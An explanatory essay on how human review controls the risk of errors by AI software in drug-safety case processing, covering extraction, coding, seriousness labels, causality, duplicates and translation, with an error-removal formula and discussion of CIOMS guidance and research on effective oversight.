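# When human review controls risk in automated drug-safety monitoring and other safety monitoring

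## How drug-safety monitoring works and where people check the software

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment, understanding and prevention of harm from medicines. Much of it happens after a medicine goes on sale, when far more people take it than took part in its trials and uncommon harms begin to appear. It relies on case reports (formally, individual case safety reports, or ICSRs), each of which records one suspected harmful reaction in one patient. Ball and Dal Pan (2022), in *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance*, say that companies send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nearly two million of these reports a year, and that several hundred thousand more come directly from the public.

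Companies and regulators increasingly use software to sort, translate, code and summarise these reports. They name human review as a main safeguard against the software's mistakes: a person examines the output and may accept, change or reject it. Whether this protects patients depends a good deal on what the reviewer can see on the screen and how far an error has already spread by then.

Suppose a 58-year-old woman in Lisbon writes to the maker of her new blood-pressure tablets. Her stomach has been upset since she started them in May, and her skin itches. Near the end she adds that her eyes turned yellow last week, the hospital kept her for three nights, and she had just finished a course of antibiotics. Reports like hers are covered by international definitions that both the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA have adopted. The definitions appear in EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline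 on post-approval safety data* (2025), in force in the EU since 18 March 2026, and in FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data*.

### From an email to a coded report

The email arrives in a general inbox, among questions about refunds and doses. Intake software classifies each message by whether it describes an adverse event. An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence in someone who took a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. If somebody suspects that the medicine did cause it, the event is called an adverse reaction. If the classifier files the email under refunds, the report is lost because no drug-safety reviewer opens it.

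A message that gets through needs at least four elements to become a case report: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect medicine, and a reaction or other reportable observation. A simple rule can check for these and show the reviewer which are missing. The woman's age alone makes her identifiable under the EMA guideline. The legal clock starts on "day zero", when anyone working for the company, including contractors, has enough information to see that all four elements are present. Because the clock starts in the inbox, a slow hand-over to the safety department uses up part of the time allowed.

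Next the software extracts the drug, dates, symptoms and outcome. Wu, Xu and two colleagues, all FDA staff, describe a pilot study of this step in *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* (2026). They used about 800 FDA reports in which people had already marked the safety-relevant concepts. They trained BioBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, on 80 per cent of the reports and tested it on the rest. They also tested Llama-4, a large general-purpose model from Meta, on the same test reports, giving it written instructions but no training on the task. A second comparison used vaccine reports.

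The measure was the F1 score, which combines recall (of the concepts really present, the share that the model finds) with precision (of the concepts that the model marks, the share that is right):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1. BioBERT reached 0.54 on the drug reports and 0.53 on the vaccine reports, while Llama-4 reached 0.42 and 0.31. The scoring was strict about where a phrase begins and ends, and Llama-4 often gave wrong positions in the text and confused one type of concept with another. Wu and colleagues say the figures illustrate that training on the task can help, but are not a definitive comparison of the models. That caution seems right, because the drug-report test set held only some 160 reports, and a newer model, or the same one with a few worked examples, might well have scored differently.

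A reviewer also can't tell from an F1 score alone how many concepts a model misses and how many of its marks are wrong. A score of 0.54 fits a model that finds 54 of every 100 concepts and is right in 54 of every 100 marks. It also fits a model that finds 90 of every 100 concepts but is right in only 39 of every 100 marks. The second model gives the reviewer the tedious job of deleting many wrong marks. The first leaves 46 of every 100 concepts unmarked, and the reviewer will find those only by reading the original email.

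The software then codes each extracted phrase by matching it to a term in MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. This standard vocabulary lets regulators count reports together when patients describe the same thing in different words. For example, "stomach upset" becomes "dyspepsia". The match can affect later assessment. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) uses the same pair of phrases as an example. Under its scoring rules, a reaction reported as "stomach upset" gets no credit for being already known from a product label that lists "dyspepsia" unless MedDRA confirms that the two are synonyms. Wu and colleagues cite a coding system with 87 to 90 per cent accuracy, but its developers built it for historical clinical-trial data, which is probably tidier than a patient's email.

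A reviewer who compares each code with the phrase beside it will catch an upset stomach coded as difficulty in swallowing. But if the extraction step missed the yellow eyes, the reviewer has no phrase or code to compare. The same problem arises with the narrative, the prose summary that, under the guideline, should stand alone as a complete medical story. Language models now draft these summaries, and Wu and colleagues warn that a coherent one may still omit clinically important details or overstate the case against the drug. A reviewer who reads only the summary can't notice an omission.

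### Serious or non-serious

"Serious" is a regulatory label for reactions with outcomes such as death, danger to life, hospital admission or lasting disability. A reaction that puts a patient in hospital for three nights qualifies, regardless of how ill the patient felt. The guideline sets a deadline of 15 calendar days for reporting reactions that are both serious and unexpected, meaning absent from the product's official labelling. In the EU, EMA requires companies to report serious reactions within 15 days and non-serious ones within 90.

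Software proposes the label from the text, and the reviewer typically confirms or changes it. Suppose the extraction step dropped the last lines of the email, leaving only an upset stomach and an itch. A reviewer who works from the extract will agree that the case is non-serious, which is correct given that information. The report may then reach the regulator up to 75 days later than it should. If the patient had lived in São Paulo, the company would not have to send a report to the EU database, EudraVigilance, because EMA asks for non-serious reactions only when they occur within the European Economic Area, according to its *EudraVigilance* page. The case also moves down the queue for follow-up, so nobody calls the hospital for the liver tests.

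The rules do little to help find such a mistake afterwards. New information from the patient or her doctor sets a new deadline, but a correction from the company's own quality check does not, so a company that discovers the hospital stay on day 60 is already 45 days late. EMA sends companies monthly notices on whether they met their deadlines, but the deadline depends on the label, so a mislabelled report that arrives on day 60 would presumably count as on time.

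### Duplicates and causes

Meanwhile, the hospital doctor has reported the same jaundice to the national regulator. Such duplicates are common, and software looks for them by comparing ages, dates, drugs and the text of the narratives. A reviewer compares each proposed pair side by side and decides whether the reports describe one patient or two. Duplicate detection seems to be among the more successful uses of automation, and Wu and colleagues report reductions in manual work of up to 60 per cent. If a duplicate is missed, one patient is counted twice, which can suggest a problem that does not exist. Wrongly merging reports about two different patients weakens a real signal, and this error is harder to spot later because the second report is no longer visible.

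The next step is causality assessment, which means judging whether the tablets caused the jaundice. Experts consider the timing, whether the jaundice faded when she stopped the tablets, whether it came back if she took them again, and whether something else could explain it, as the antibiotics could here. One common aid, the Naranjo scale, has ten such questions, and the points for each answer are added up. A total of 9 or more means definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026, *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*). With another aid, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC), experts use their judgement to choose a category such as "Certain" or "Unlikely".

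For an unsolicited email, the answer does not decide whether the company reports the case, because an unsolicited report counts as a suspected reaction under the guideline. If the woman had instead told a nurse in the company's patient-support programme, her account would have been a solicited report, and the company would have submitted it only if she or the company saw a reasonable possibility that the tablets were the cause. For a solicited report, a wrong answer of "unrelated" can therefore keep the case from reaching the regulator.

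Software can propose a category here too, with a short justification for the reviewer to read. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 on 337 drug-level judgements from 55 FDA cases, comparing the answers with the majority view of three experts. Accuracy ranged from 0.58 to 0.80 depending on the model and the instructions. The experts had rated 61 per cent of the drug–event pairs "Unlikely", so always answering "Unlikely" would have been more accurate than the weakest set-up. The most accurate set-up reached an F1 of only 0.29 on "Possible", the category that would roughly fit a patient with jaundice and a recent course of antibiotics. The cases were also unusually clean, chosen because they had complete dates for every drug. Heckmann and colleagues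 tested much smaller biomedical models on 150 reports and got at best 64 per cent agreement with their experts.

Human reviewers also have no known correct answers to check against. Wu and colleagues cite full agreement among human assessors of about 61 per cent on a simple two-way causality question, while the two experts in the study by Heckmann and colleagues agreed on all 150 reports, so agreement evidently varies a great deal with the cases and how the assessors work. In a pilot on one series of cases, Wu and colleagues also found that a language model was overconfident about unclear cases, accepting them as fit for a causal judgement when human reviewers thought them too ambiguous.

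### From one report to a signal

The company sends the finished report electronically, in a fixed format. The report can then pass from EudraVigilance to VigiBase, the WHO's global database, which *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) puts at over 40 million reports. EudraVigilance's American counterpart, long known as FAERS, moved into a new system called AEMS on 11 March 2026. The FDA lists AI-based tools for redaction and digitisation among AEMS's features.

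The databases are too large for anyone to read every report, so regulators and companies screen them statistically for signals. A signal is information that suggests a new or changed link between a medicine and a harm and that deserves investigation. The usual method, disproportionality analysis, compares a reaction's share of the reports for one drug with its share of the reports for all other drugs. If the Lisbon tablets have 400 reports and 4 of them are of jaundice, the share is 1 per cent. If the share for other drugs is 0.4 per cent, the ratio is 2.5, and a screening rule with a threshold of 2 would flag it. But if the software coded two of the four patients only as "dyspepsia" and "itching", the share falls to 0.5 per cent and the ratio to 1.25. Jaundice is then missing from the list of flagged drug–reaction pairs that the reviewer sees at this stage, so she cannot make up for the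 coding errors an earlier reviewer missed, however carefully she checks the list.

### How much of this the software can take over

Wu and colleagues sort the steps by what they call computability. A task is computable when people can define its inputs and outputs, specify the processing closely enough to trace it, and judge the result by reproducible criteria. Completeness checks, duplicate detection and the extraction of predefined facts largely meet these conditions and are increasingly open to automation. Causality assessment meets them poorly because no one has yet specified how experts combine the evidence, so it still depends on expert judgement. Wu and colleagues want final decisions to remain under human oversight, but accept that the boundary between computable tasks and those needing expert judgement may shift as models improve.

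The earlier paper by Ball and Dal Pan relied more on scores. They argued that using a system's output without human review would require an F1 approaching 1.0, and the published systems fell short: 0.36 for finding the sentence that describes the event, 0.91 for the reporter's occupation, 0.76 to 0.79 for seriousness, and 0.71 for causality. They concluded that the work needed a "human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person can intervene in every decision cycle. Guidance from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) lists this arrangement alongside looser forms of oversight. The conclusion about causality did not change after large language models arrived. Robert Ball is an author of both papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be. The test results from Ha's and Heckmann's teams are better support.

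Ball and Dal Pan also consider software that sets aside reports with too little information to be worth an expert's time. A cautious threshold saves little work because it sets aside few reports, but a less cautious one leaves some valuable reports unread. Checking a small random sample of the discarded reports would probably miss some of the valuable ones. They therefore suggest sampling more heavily near the threshold and running a separate rule that picks out reports of grave reactions, such as drug-induced liver injury, whatever score the first program gave them. Such a rule could catch the Lisbon email, but only if it searched the woman's own words rather than the extract.

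Other safety work follows the same sequence, in which a system flags or labels a case, a person reviews it, and someone acts. In hospitals, software can flag that a patient is taking metoprolol together with verapamil, two heart drugs that interact. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* recommends that a pharmacist or physician confirm such an alert before anyone changes the prescription, partly because GPT-4 missed several clinically significant interactions in simulated cases. But confirming alerts does not catch interactions the software failed to flag. Reviewers may also face many false alarms. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* cites a comparison in which a language model caught about 95 per cent of adverse events in cancer patients' records, but only about 15 per cent of its flags were correct, or nearly six false alarms for each real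 event. With medical devices, the manufacturer labels each report as a death, an injury or a malfunction, often wrongly. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reversed the usual order by having a language model relabel the reports from their descriptions, without access to the manufacturer's codes.

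## When a review step reduces risk

A drug company may have people check its software's seriousness labels so that fewer serious reports reach the regulator late, to measure how often the software is wrong, or to have someone who can answer for each label if an inspector asks. One reviewer can serve all these purposes. But she can also measure the errors and answer for the labels while hardly changing the number of late reports, and then her review does not control the risk.

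### Risk control, evidence and accountability

The term "risk control" comes from safety engineering. ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Risk control means choosing and carrying out measures that reduce risks to specified levels or keep them there. The risk that remains is the residual risk. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023) uses the same definition of risk for the quality of medicines, and treats lowering the probability or severity of harm as ways to reduce risk. Applying these definitions to case reports goes slightly beyond the scope of both documents, but the definitions are not specific to devices or factories.

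Much of the possible harm from a wrong seriousness label falls on people other than the patient in the report. The woman in Lisbon has already been in hospital with jaundice, but if the company sends her report 75 days late, other patients may keep taking the tablets without a warning. Correcting the label makes this less likely and can also make the harm less severe, for example if a follow-up call leads her doctor to keep her off the tablets before they do more damage.

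Counting the software's mistakes protects people only if someone then repairs the software or checks more of its output. The ICH guideline accordingly says that better detection of hazards might form part of a strategy for controlling risk. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) combines the two purposes, calling human oversight essential for both monitoring performance and making corrections. It says that this oversight increases accountability, but that human review alone does not guarantee accurate output.

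Making a reviewer accountable does not necessarily reduce risk, because signing off on a wrong label does not correct it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. People in that position may not even feel responsible. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The EU's data-protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, which is close to the definition of a risk control. But it counts more accountable decisions among those outcomes, so a review step could meet part of its definition without preventing any harm.

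### Counting the errors that review removes

For any review step, the number of errors removed is:

errors removed = system errors × coverage × detection rate × correction rate

Coverage is the share of the system's errors that reach a reviewer at all. The detection rate is the share of those errors that the reviewer notices. The correction rate is the share of noticed errors that somebody puts right in time to matter. If a report was due on day 15 and a reviewer fixes its label on day 60, the fix probably should not count. Residual error is what remains, including the mistakes that reviewers add:

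residual error = system errors − errors removed + errors that reviewers introduce

The arithmetic must be correct because each rate applies only to the errors left over from the previous step. A company still has to find out how large the rates are in its own work.

Since the rates multiply, the share of errors removed cannot exceed the smallest of them. Suppose reviewers notice 95 per cent of the errors they see, and the company corrects 95 per cent of those in time. If only 2 per cent of errors reach the reviewers, review removes less than 2 per cent of the total, and training the reviewers further would achieve almost nothing. Even if all three rates are 80 per cent, review removes only about half of the errors.

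The following example uses invented numbers to show how the formula works. A company receives 100,000 reports, of which 30,000 are serious. Its software labels 2 per cent of the serious ones, or 600 reports, as non-serious. For simplicity, it labels every non-serious report correctly, so the non-serious pile holds 70,600 reports, including the 600 mislabelled ones. Reviewers notice 70 per cent of the wrong labels they see, and the company corrects 90 per cent of those in time.

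| What people review | Coverage | Detection rate | Errors noticed | Errors corrected | Serious reports still labelled non-serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only reports labelled serious | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Random 10% of the non-serious pile | 0.1 | 0.7 | 42 | 38 | 562 |
| The whole non-serious pile | 1 | 0.7 | 420 | 378 | 222 |
| The whole non-serious pile, with weaker detection | 1 | 0.3 | 180 | 162 | 438 |

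A full review at the higher detection rate still leaves 222 errors. Reviewers failed to notice 180 of them. They noticed the other 42, but nobody corrected them in time, perhaps because the reviewer could only recommend a change or because the queue was too long.

A detection rate of 0.3 is plausible. CIOMS warns that people miss very rare errors more often than frequent ones and tend to accept the software's answer. Such errors are rare here, with fewer than 1 in 100 reports in the non-serious group labelled wrongly.

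The detection rate may also be lower in a full review, because reviewers must read ten times as many reports as in the sample and may notice less when hurried. Even so, a full review with a detection rate of 0.3 corrects more than four times as many labels as the sample with a rate of 0.7. The two would correct the same number only if the full review's detection rate fell to 0.07. At a rate of 0.3, however, full review requires reading about 436 reports for each corrected label, compared with about 187 in the sample.

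### Reviewing only what the software flags

People who review only what a system flags can remove its false alarms, but they cannot recover what it missed. In the top row of the table, the company assigns its reviewers to the reports that the software labels serious, because serious reports matter most. All 600 errors are among the other reports, so coverage is zero, and the reviewers' skill and authority cannot change the result.

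The reviewers may still look productive. Suppose the software also labels 700 non-serious reports as serious. At the same detection and correction rates, the reviewers would correct 441 of them. Their manager would see hundreds of corrections in the log, but the log would not show the 600 serious reports that nobody opened.

CIOMS gives almost this case as an example. When a program that detects seriousness turns out to miss serious cases, CIOMS suggests that people could review every case the program classed as non-serious, where the missed cases would be, until the company understands and fixes the problem. But somebody must first discover that the program is missing cases, and a company that reviews only the cases classed as serious is unlikely to discover this from its own review.

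A flag can help more if it reflects something other than the label. CIOMS mentions systems that pass cases that are difficult for the software to a human specialist. Suppose that 400 of the 600 errors are among the 7,000 non-serious labels to which the software assigns the lowest confidence. Reviewing those 7,000 takes about as much work as reviewing the random sample, but corrects 252 errors instead of 38.

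Nobody now reviews the other 200 errors, and the Lisbon report could easily be one of them. If the extraction step dropped the lines about the hospital, the program's confidence in the non-serious label would be high because the evidence against it is missing. Ball and Dal Pan's proposed separate rule for grave reactions could still find the case in the original email.

Even a full review can miss an error caused by the same missing lines if the reviewer sees only the extract. One could record this as a failure of coverage, because the error never reached her, or of detection, because she didn't notice it. The product is zero either way. The remedy is to show her the email, since concentrating harder on the extract wouldn't help.

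The number of system errors also depends on where the count begins. If the intake software filed the woman's email under refunds, the email never became one of the 100,000 reports, so the 222 errors left after a full review do not include it. To know how many serious reactions it misses in total, a company would have to apply the formula to the intake step as well.

### What a small sample can reveal

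Reviewing a random 10 per cent of the reports corrects about 38 of the 600 wrong labels, so by itself it controls little of the risk. It is much more useful for estimating how many labels are wrong. The reviewers notice 42 wrong labels among 7,060 reports, which suggests about 420 among all the reports. That estimate is too low because the reviewers miss some errors. If the company knows their detection rate, for instance from planting known errors in their work, it can divide 420 by that rate, here 0.7, to get 600.

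Chance also affects the result, but not enough to make it useless. Repeated samples from the same pile would usually give between about 30 and 54 noticed errors. If the software began to mislabel 4 per cent of serious reports instead of 2, the expected number would be 84, which would be hard to explain by chance.

The 42 reports may also have something in common. Suppose that half of them are long emails whose last lines the extraction step dropped. Repairing that step could prevent about 300 errors in the next 100,000 reports, nearly eight times as many as the reviewers corrected by hand. The company could also run the repaired software on the old reports, although some corrections would come too late to help. Someone has to look for the pattern, though, and have the power to get the software changed.

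Small samples often miss rare faults. At these rates, reviewers have about a 70 per cent chance of missing a fault that affects only five reports. If those five reports describe deaths, the fault could be serious even though the average error rate is low. The company can review more of the reports in which a mistake would do the most harm, but it needs a way to identify them that does not depend on the label it is checking.

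CIOMS suggests that a company might begin with a high percentage of human review and reduce it as its confidence in the software grows, using indicators fixed in advance and experts' checks of sample output. With each reduction, reviewers check less of the software's output and catch a smaller share of its errors. This can be reasonable when the software makes few errors or when its errors do little harm. The company still has to sample enough output to notice if the number of errors rises again.

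### Errors that reviewers introduce

Reviewers make mistakes of their own. Under the ICH guideline, companies should check whether controlling one risk creates new ones, and BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* requires the same check of device manufacturers. In the invented example, suppose reviewers doing a full review wrongly upgrade 0.5 per cent of the 70,000 reports that are truly non-serious. That adds 350 wrong labels to the 222 that remain, for a total of 572, only 28 fewer than the 600 before the review. At a detection rate of 0.3, the total is 788, so the review increases the number of errors.

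A plain count of errors is misleading here because the 350 errors are less harmful than missed serious reports. An unnecessary upgrade makes the company rush a submission and takes up an assessor's time that could go to something more urgent. A missed serious report can delay a warning. At a detection rate of 0.7, the full review does more good than harm if a missed serious report is at least about as bad as an unnecessary upgrade. At 0.3, the missed report has to be a little more than twice as bad. Neither condition seems hard to meet, though the calculation leaves out the reviewers' time.

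How often reviewers notice errors is connected to how often they add them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, explain this with signal detection theory, which distinguishes a reviewer's sensitivity (how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones) from her response bias (how readily she reports an error on given evidence). Instructing reviewers to upgrade a case to serious whenever they are in doubt changes their response bias but does not make them any better at telling serious cases from non-serious ones.

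The textbook version of the theory assumes that the evidence a reviewer perceives follows one bell curve for right labels and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. On that assumption, a reviewer who notices 70 per cent of the errors and wrongly upgrades 0.5 per cent of the non-serious reports would have to wrongly upgrade about 3.4 per cent to notice 90 per cent of the errors. In the example, the company would correct the labels of 108 more serious reports and make about 2,060 more needless upgrades, or about 19 for each extra correction. That might be worthwhile for a drug with a suspected liver problem, but perhaps not for every product. Showing the reviewer the original email could improve her sensitivity, so that she notices more errors without the extra needless upgrades.

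### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, also take reducing risk as the main purpose of human oversight. They approach it by asking what must be true of the person who does it. On their definition, a person is effective in oversight if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A reviewer who can change the label before the deadline has this power. One whose comments go into a field that nobody reads does not.
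- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about her situation, including what the risk is and what she could do about it.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on a course of action and carry it through, which includes being able to keep her attention on the task.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due weight.

These conditions matter because a person can usually be relied on to avert a risk only if some action would avert it and she can take that action, knows when to take it, and wants to. As in the formula, if one condition fails completely, meeting the others does not help. For example, a reviewer who knows when to stop the system and wants to stop it cannot do so if the stop button does not work.

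The conditions are related to the rates, but not one to one. Causal power mostly affects the correction rate. Epistemic access and self-control mostly affect the detection rate, although a distracted reviewer may also forget to send a correction she meant to make. Poor intentions can lower either rate or lead the reviewer to introduce errors.

Coverage is harder to match to one of the four conditions. A reviewer might see only the reports that the software labels serious. She reads the original emails, can change any label, stays alert and wants to protect patients. She meets all four conditions for those reports, yet the 600 errors remain because they are in reports she never sees. Sterz and colleagues could fairly answer that she therefore has no epistemic access to the risk that matters. Their definition would then give the right result, but only for someone who already knows to ask about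 the reports she doesn't see. Listing coverage separately makes that question explicit.

Some of their practical advice could even raise the risk. They suggest that reviewers may gain better epistemic access if a tool selects which outputs they see. Their example is a hiring tool that identifies applicants whom the system has obviously assessed fairly, which leaves the reviewer far fewer cases, and she may well understand those better. But if the tool is wrong about an applicant it set aside, nobody will notice. Whether the selection lowers the risk depends on how much detection improves and how many errors reviewers no longer see. In the drug-safety example, a tool that cut coverage from 1 to 0.5 would have to raise detection from 0.3 to above 0.6 before the reviewers corrected more errors than without it.

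Sterz and colleagues also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. This is awkward for a company that employs reviewers mainly so that someone answers for the result. A reviewer who sees only the extract of the Lisbon email cannot know about the hospital stay, so she cannot reduce the risk. By the same reasoning, she is not morally responsible for the missed case, even though her name is on it. Her legal position may be different, and Sterz and colleagues caution against treating moral and legal responsibility as the same.

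Their definition helps less with a reviewer who meets the conditions reasonably well but still misses many errors. They accept that effectiveness comes in degrees and say that calling someone effective means she is effective enough for her context, but they don't say how much is enough. In the invented example, a detection rate of 0.3 leaves 216 more serious reports with the wrong label than a rate of 0.7, so a company would want to know which rate is closer to its own.

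A company can check the four conditions before the software has processed any reports, when it has no error counts to put into the formula. The conditions also distinguish between causes that look alike in the figures. A correction rate of 0.2 might mean that reviewers are not allowed to change labels, or that they are also responsible for keeping the number of urgent reports down and are reluctant to add to it. Adding staff would not solve either problem. The formula also has no term for a reviewer who decides that the software is unfit for use and has it switched off, which may prevent more harm than any number of individual corrections. It also requires an agreed right answer. Experts usually agree on whether a reaction is serious, but they often disagree about whether a drug caused it, and then nobody can say exactly how many errors there were to remove.

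Later work has mostly kept the four conditions while asking for more evidence. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts them and adds advice on designing the job. For example, it says that designers cannot keep out people with bad intentions, but that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write software, notes that Sterz and colleagues provide no empirical validation. It recommends checking the conditions against a record of what people and systems did rather than against a policy document. The criticism is fair, but Sterz and colleagues offered a conceptual paper, and they say themselves that working out which features of a job help or hinder the conditions will take considerable empirical research.

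Markus Langer and Kevin Baum, two of the original team, have since moved closer to measuring results. Their 2025 paper with Veronika Lazar, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrasts checklists, which might cover whether a stop button exists, with studies of whether people detect wrong outputs and accurately override them. They consider checklists cheap but possibly ineffective, and the studies informative but expensive.

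Langer and Baum also worked with Gaube and colleagues on a framework for judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It includes "systemic" oversight, in which people watch a system's performance over many cases and retrain or redesign it. Sterz and colleagues had expressly excluded performance monitoring from human oversight. The change matters for the 10 per cent sample, whose main value is exposing faults that someone can then repair. The newer framework also covers whether reviewers have the right information, can detect and interpret it, and are able to intervene. These conditions roughly correspond to coverage, detection and correction. Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. They found that it helped to clarify who was responsible for what, but they were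 testing whether the template was practical and did not measure whether any of the four arrangements reduced harm.

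## What the reviewer is asked to do

Suppose the company's entire procedure for seriousness labels is "the reviewer verifies the AI output". Each reviewer has to guess what verifying means. She might check that the codes match the extracted phrases, or that the label follows from the extract. But she would find the Lisbon woman's hospital stay only by comparing the label with the original email, which the procedure does not mention.

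### Correcting a case and watching the system

The sentence also doesn't distinguish between two jobs. Case correction means finding and fixing the errors in one report before it goes out. System monitoring means tracking across many reports how often the software is wrong, in what ways, and whether its errors are changing.

A single queue of reports rarely suits both case correction and monitoring. For case correction, reviewers should start with the reports where errors are most likely or would do the most harm. For monitoring, they need a random sample and must record correct outputs as well as wrong ones. In the earlier example, 400 of the 600 wrong labels were among the 7,000 in which the software had the least confidence. Reviewers who notice 70 per cent of the errors would find 280 there, or 4 per cent of the labels they read, which makes it a good queue for corrections. But anyone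 who took 4 per cent as the software's general error rate would expect about 2,800 wrong labels among the 70,600 reports in the non-serious pile, when there are only 600.

A reviewer who has both jobs and no list of errors to look for may do neither. Suppose she opens the extract of the Lisbon email, sees that "stomach upset" has the right code and that the age is filled in, and clicks "verified". She has not corrected the case, because nobody told her to look for outcomes missing from the extract. Her click also records the extract as correct in the monitoring data. A doctor who assesses the case later may assume that the reviewer compared it with the email.

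A reviewer who finds the missing lines may still not help the monitoring. If twelve reviewers each fix one such case in a month without reporting it, the same fault has appeared twelve times, but none of them has reason to think it is more than a one-off error. Somebody has to collect the corrections by type and compare them with earlier months.

Reviewers given a list of error types may stop looking for errors that aren't on it. That is a reason to keep the list short, add a category for other errors, and update it from the monitoring results. In its 2025 report, CIOMS similarly advises companies to train staff on the known limitations that make human review necessary.

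### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Chapter 4 of the CIOMS report takes three types of human oversight from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. A reviewer who confirms or changes each seriousness label is a human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the system has more autonomy, and people intervene in its design and monitor its operation, for example by checking a sample of labels each month. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its legal and social effects, and decides when to use it. For example, the head of drug safety might decide that the software may not label reports about a product with a suspected liver problem.

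Case correction usually needs a human in the loop and monitoring a human on the loop, but these terms are too loose to define a reviewer's job. CIOMS notes that their boundaries vary between sources, and its own definitions changed between the draft and the final version. *International group proposes best practices for AI in pharmacovigilance* (Eglovitch, 2025) quotes the May 2025 draft, in which "human-on-the-loop" included a machine returning a result that a human then checks. A reviewer who confirms every label would fit that description, but the final definition puts her in the loop. A company that wrote "human-on-the-loop" into its procedures in the summer of 2025 may therefore have meant a check of every report, while a new employee could read it as a check of a few. Procedures are clearer if they state whether a person must check an output before anyone uses it.

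CIOMS wants the level of monitoring to be proportional to the potential impact of an undetected mistake. If the software codes an upset stomach wrongly, a later assessor may notice because the code sits beside the patient's phrase, but no later assessor will see an email that the software has filed under refunds. By this rule, the intake filter deserves closer checking than the coding step, although a reviewer would have more visible mistakes to correct there.

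Several of the chapter's other demands concern the review process itself:

- Companies should apply quality assurance to the oversight as well as to the software, and their quality staff should understand the oversight strategy well enough to judge whether it is adequate.
- If the software performs worse than people do, or its risks are unacceptably high, the company must consider manual steps in which a person fully controls the final output.
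- After a change to the software, reviewers should give priority to samples that test the change.
- If no person is in or on the loop in any major or supporting process, the company should justify this with a risk assessment and put other safeguards in place.

CIOMS acknowledges in the chapter that review alone does not guarantee accuracy. In the passage on generative AI, it also asks that processes be "demonstrated to be effective" and remain dependable even when the software makes errors. CIOMS is right to ask for this, and it makes just as much sense for older kinds of software. A signed procedure would not be enough, because a signature shows only that somebody was supposed to check.

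One of the report's own use cases shows how hard the rule about absent reviewers can be to follow. An unnamed regulator uses software to find duplicates among more than 30 million old reports and about 8,000 new ones a day, far too many for people to confirm each result. In an early test, the algorithm found 77 per cent of the known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports but only 13 per cent among reports on biologics, and the developers then refined it. Medical reviewers can check the groups of duplicates when they study a particular series of cases, but nobody checks most of the duplicates that the software removes before statistical screening. The rule would require a risk assessment for this unchecked step, and the regulator had not finished one. It also had no solid quality-assurance plan for routine use, though it was planning periodic audits. CIOMS points out that its use cases predate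 the guidance, so the regulator did not knowingly break the rule.

### Who checks a machine translation

In another use case, a pharmaceutical company and its contractor have used machine translation for reports from patients and doctors since 2021, starting with Portuguese and later adding five more languages. If the Lisbon email had gone through this system, the following people would have shared the work of checking it.

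| Who | What they see | What they can do | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local team that received the email | The complete original | Contact the patient again | Translation errors, unless someone asks them to compare the texts |
| Contractor's translators | Every translation, with the original after removal of personal details | Edit the translation | Errors they overlook, and anything lost with the personal details |
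| Joint project team | A quality score for each language | Look for a fall in quality and improve the model | Rare errors that hardly change the score |
| Company's quality staff | A sample of finished intake results, including translations | Find faults in the contractor's work | Errors outside the sample |

The translators correct cases, and the project team does most of the monitoring. The contractor is responsible for the translation, while the company remains ultimately accountable. This is much clearer than "the reviewer verifies the AI output". But CIOMS doesn't say which errors the translators look for first, how long they have for each text, or whether the company's quality staff can read Portuguese. If the staff can't, they can check whether the English is coherent but not whether a sentence is missing.

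The quality score, BLEU, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the words and short phrases of a translation overlap with those of a reference translation. The project team treats 0.6 or more as the standard of a human translator. Suppose a 200-word email loses the eight words "the hospital kept me there for three nights". Under the usual formula, the penalty for short translations would lower that email's score from 0.60 to about 0.58, and the average over thousands of emails would hardly change. The score can show a general decline in quality, but the project team has to rely on the translators to catch omissions like this one.

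The monitoring also depends on the translators because the system stores their edited translations and learns from them. If a translator overlooks the missing words, the system learns from the faulty text as an example of a good translation. If the team also draws its reference translations from these edited texts, the score could be based on faulty references.

CIOMS says of this use case that any failure of the translation software "would be immediately detected and corrected" because people check every text. That is hard to reconcile with the concession in chapter 4. Even when translators check every text, the detection rate depends on how well they spot failures, and CIOMS gives no figure for it.

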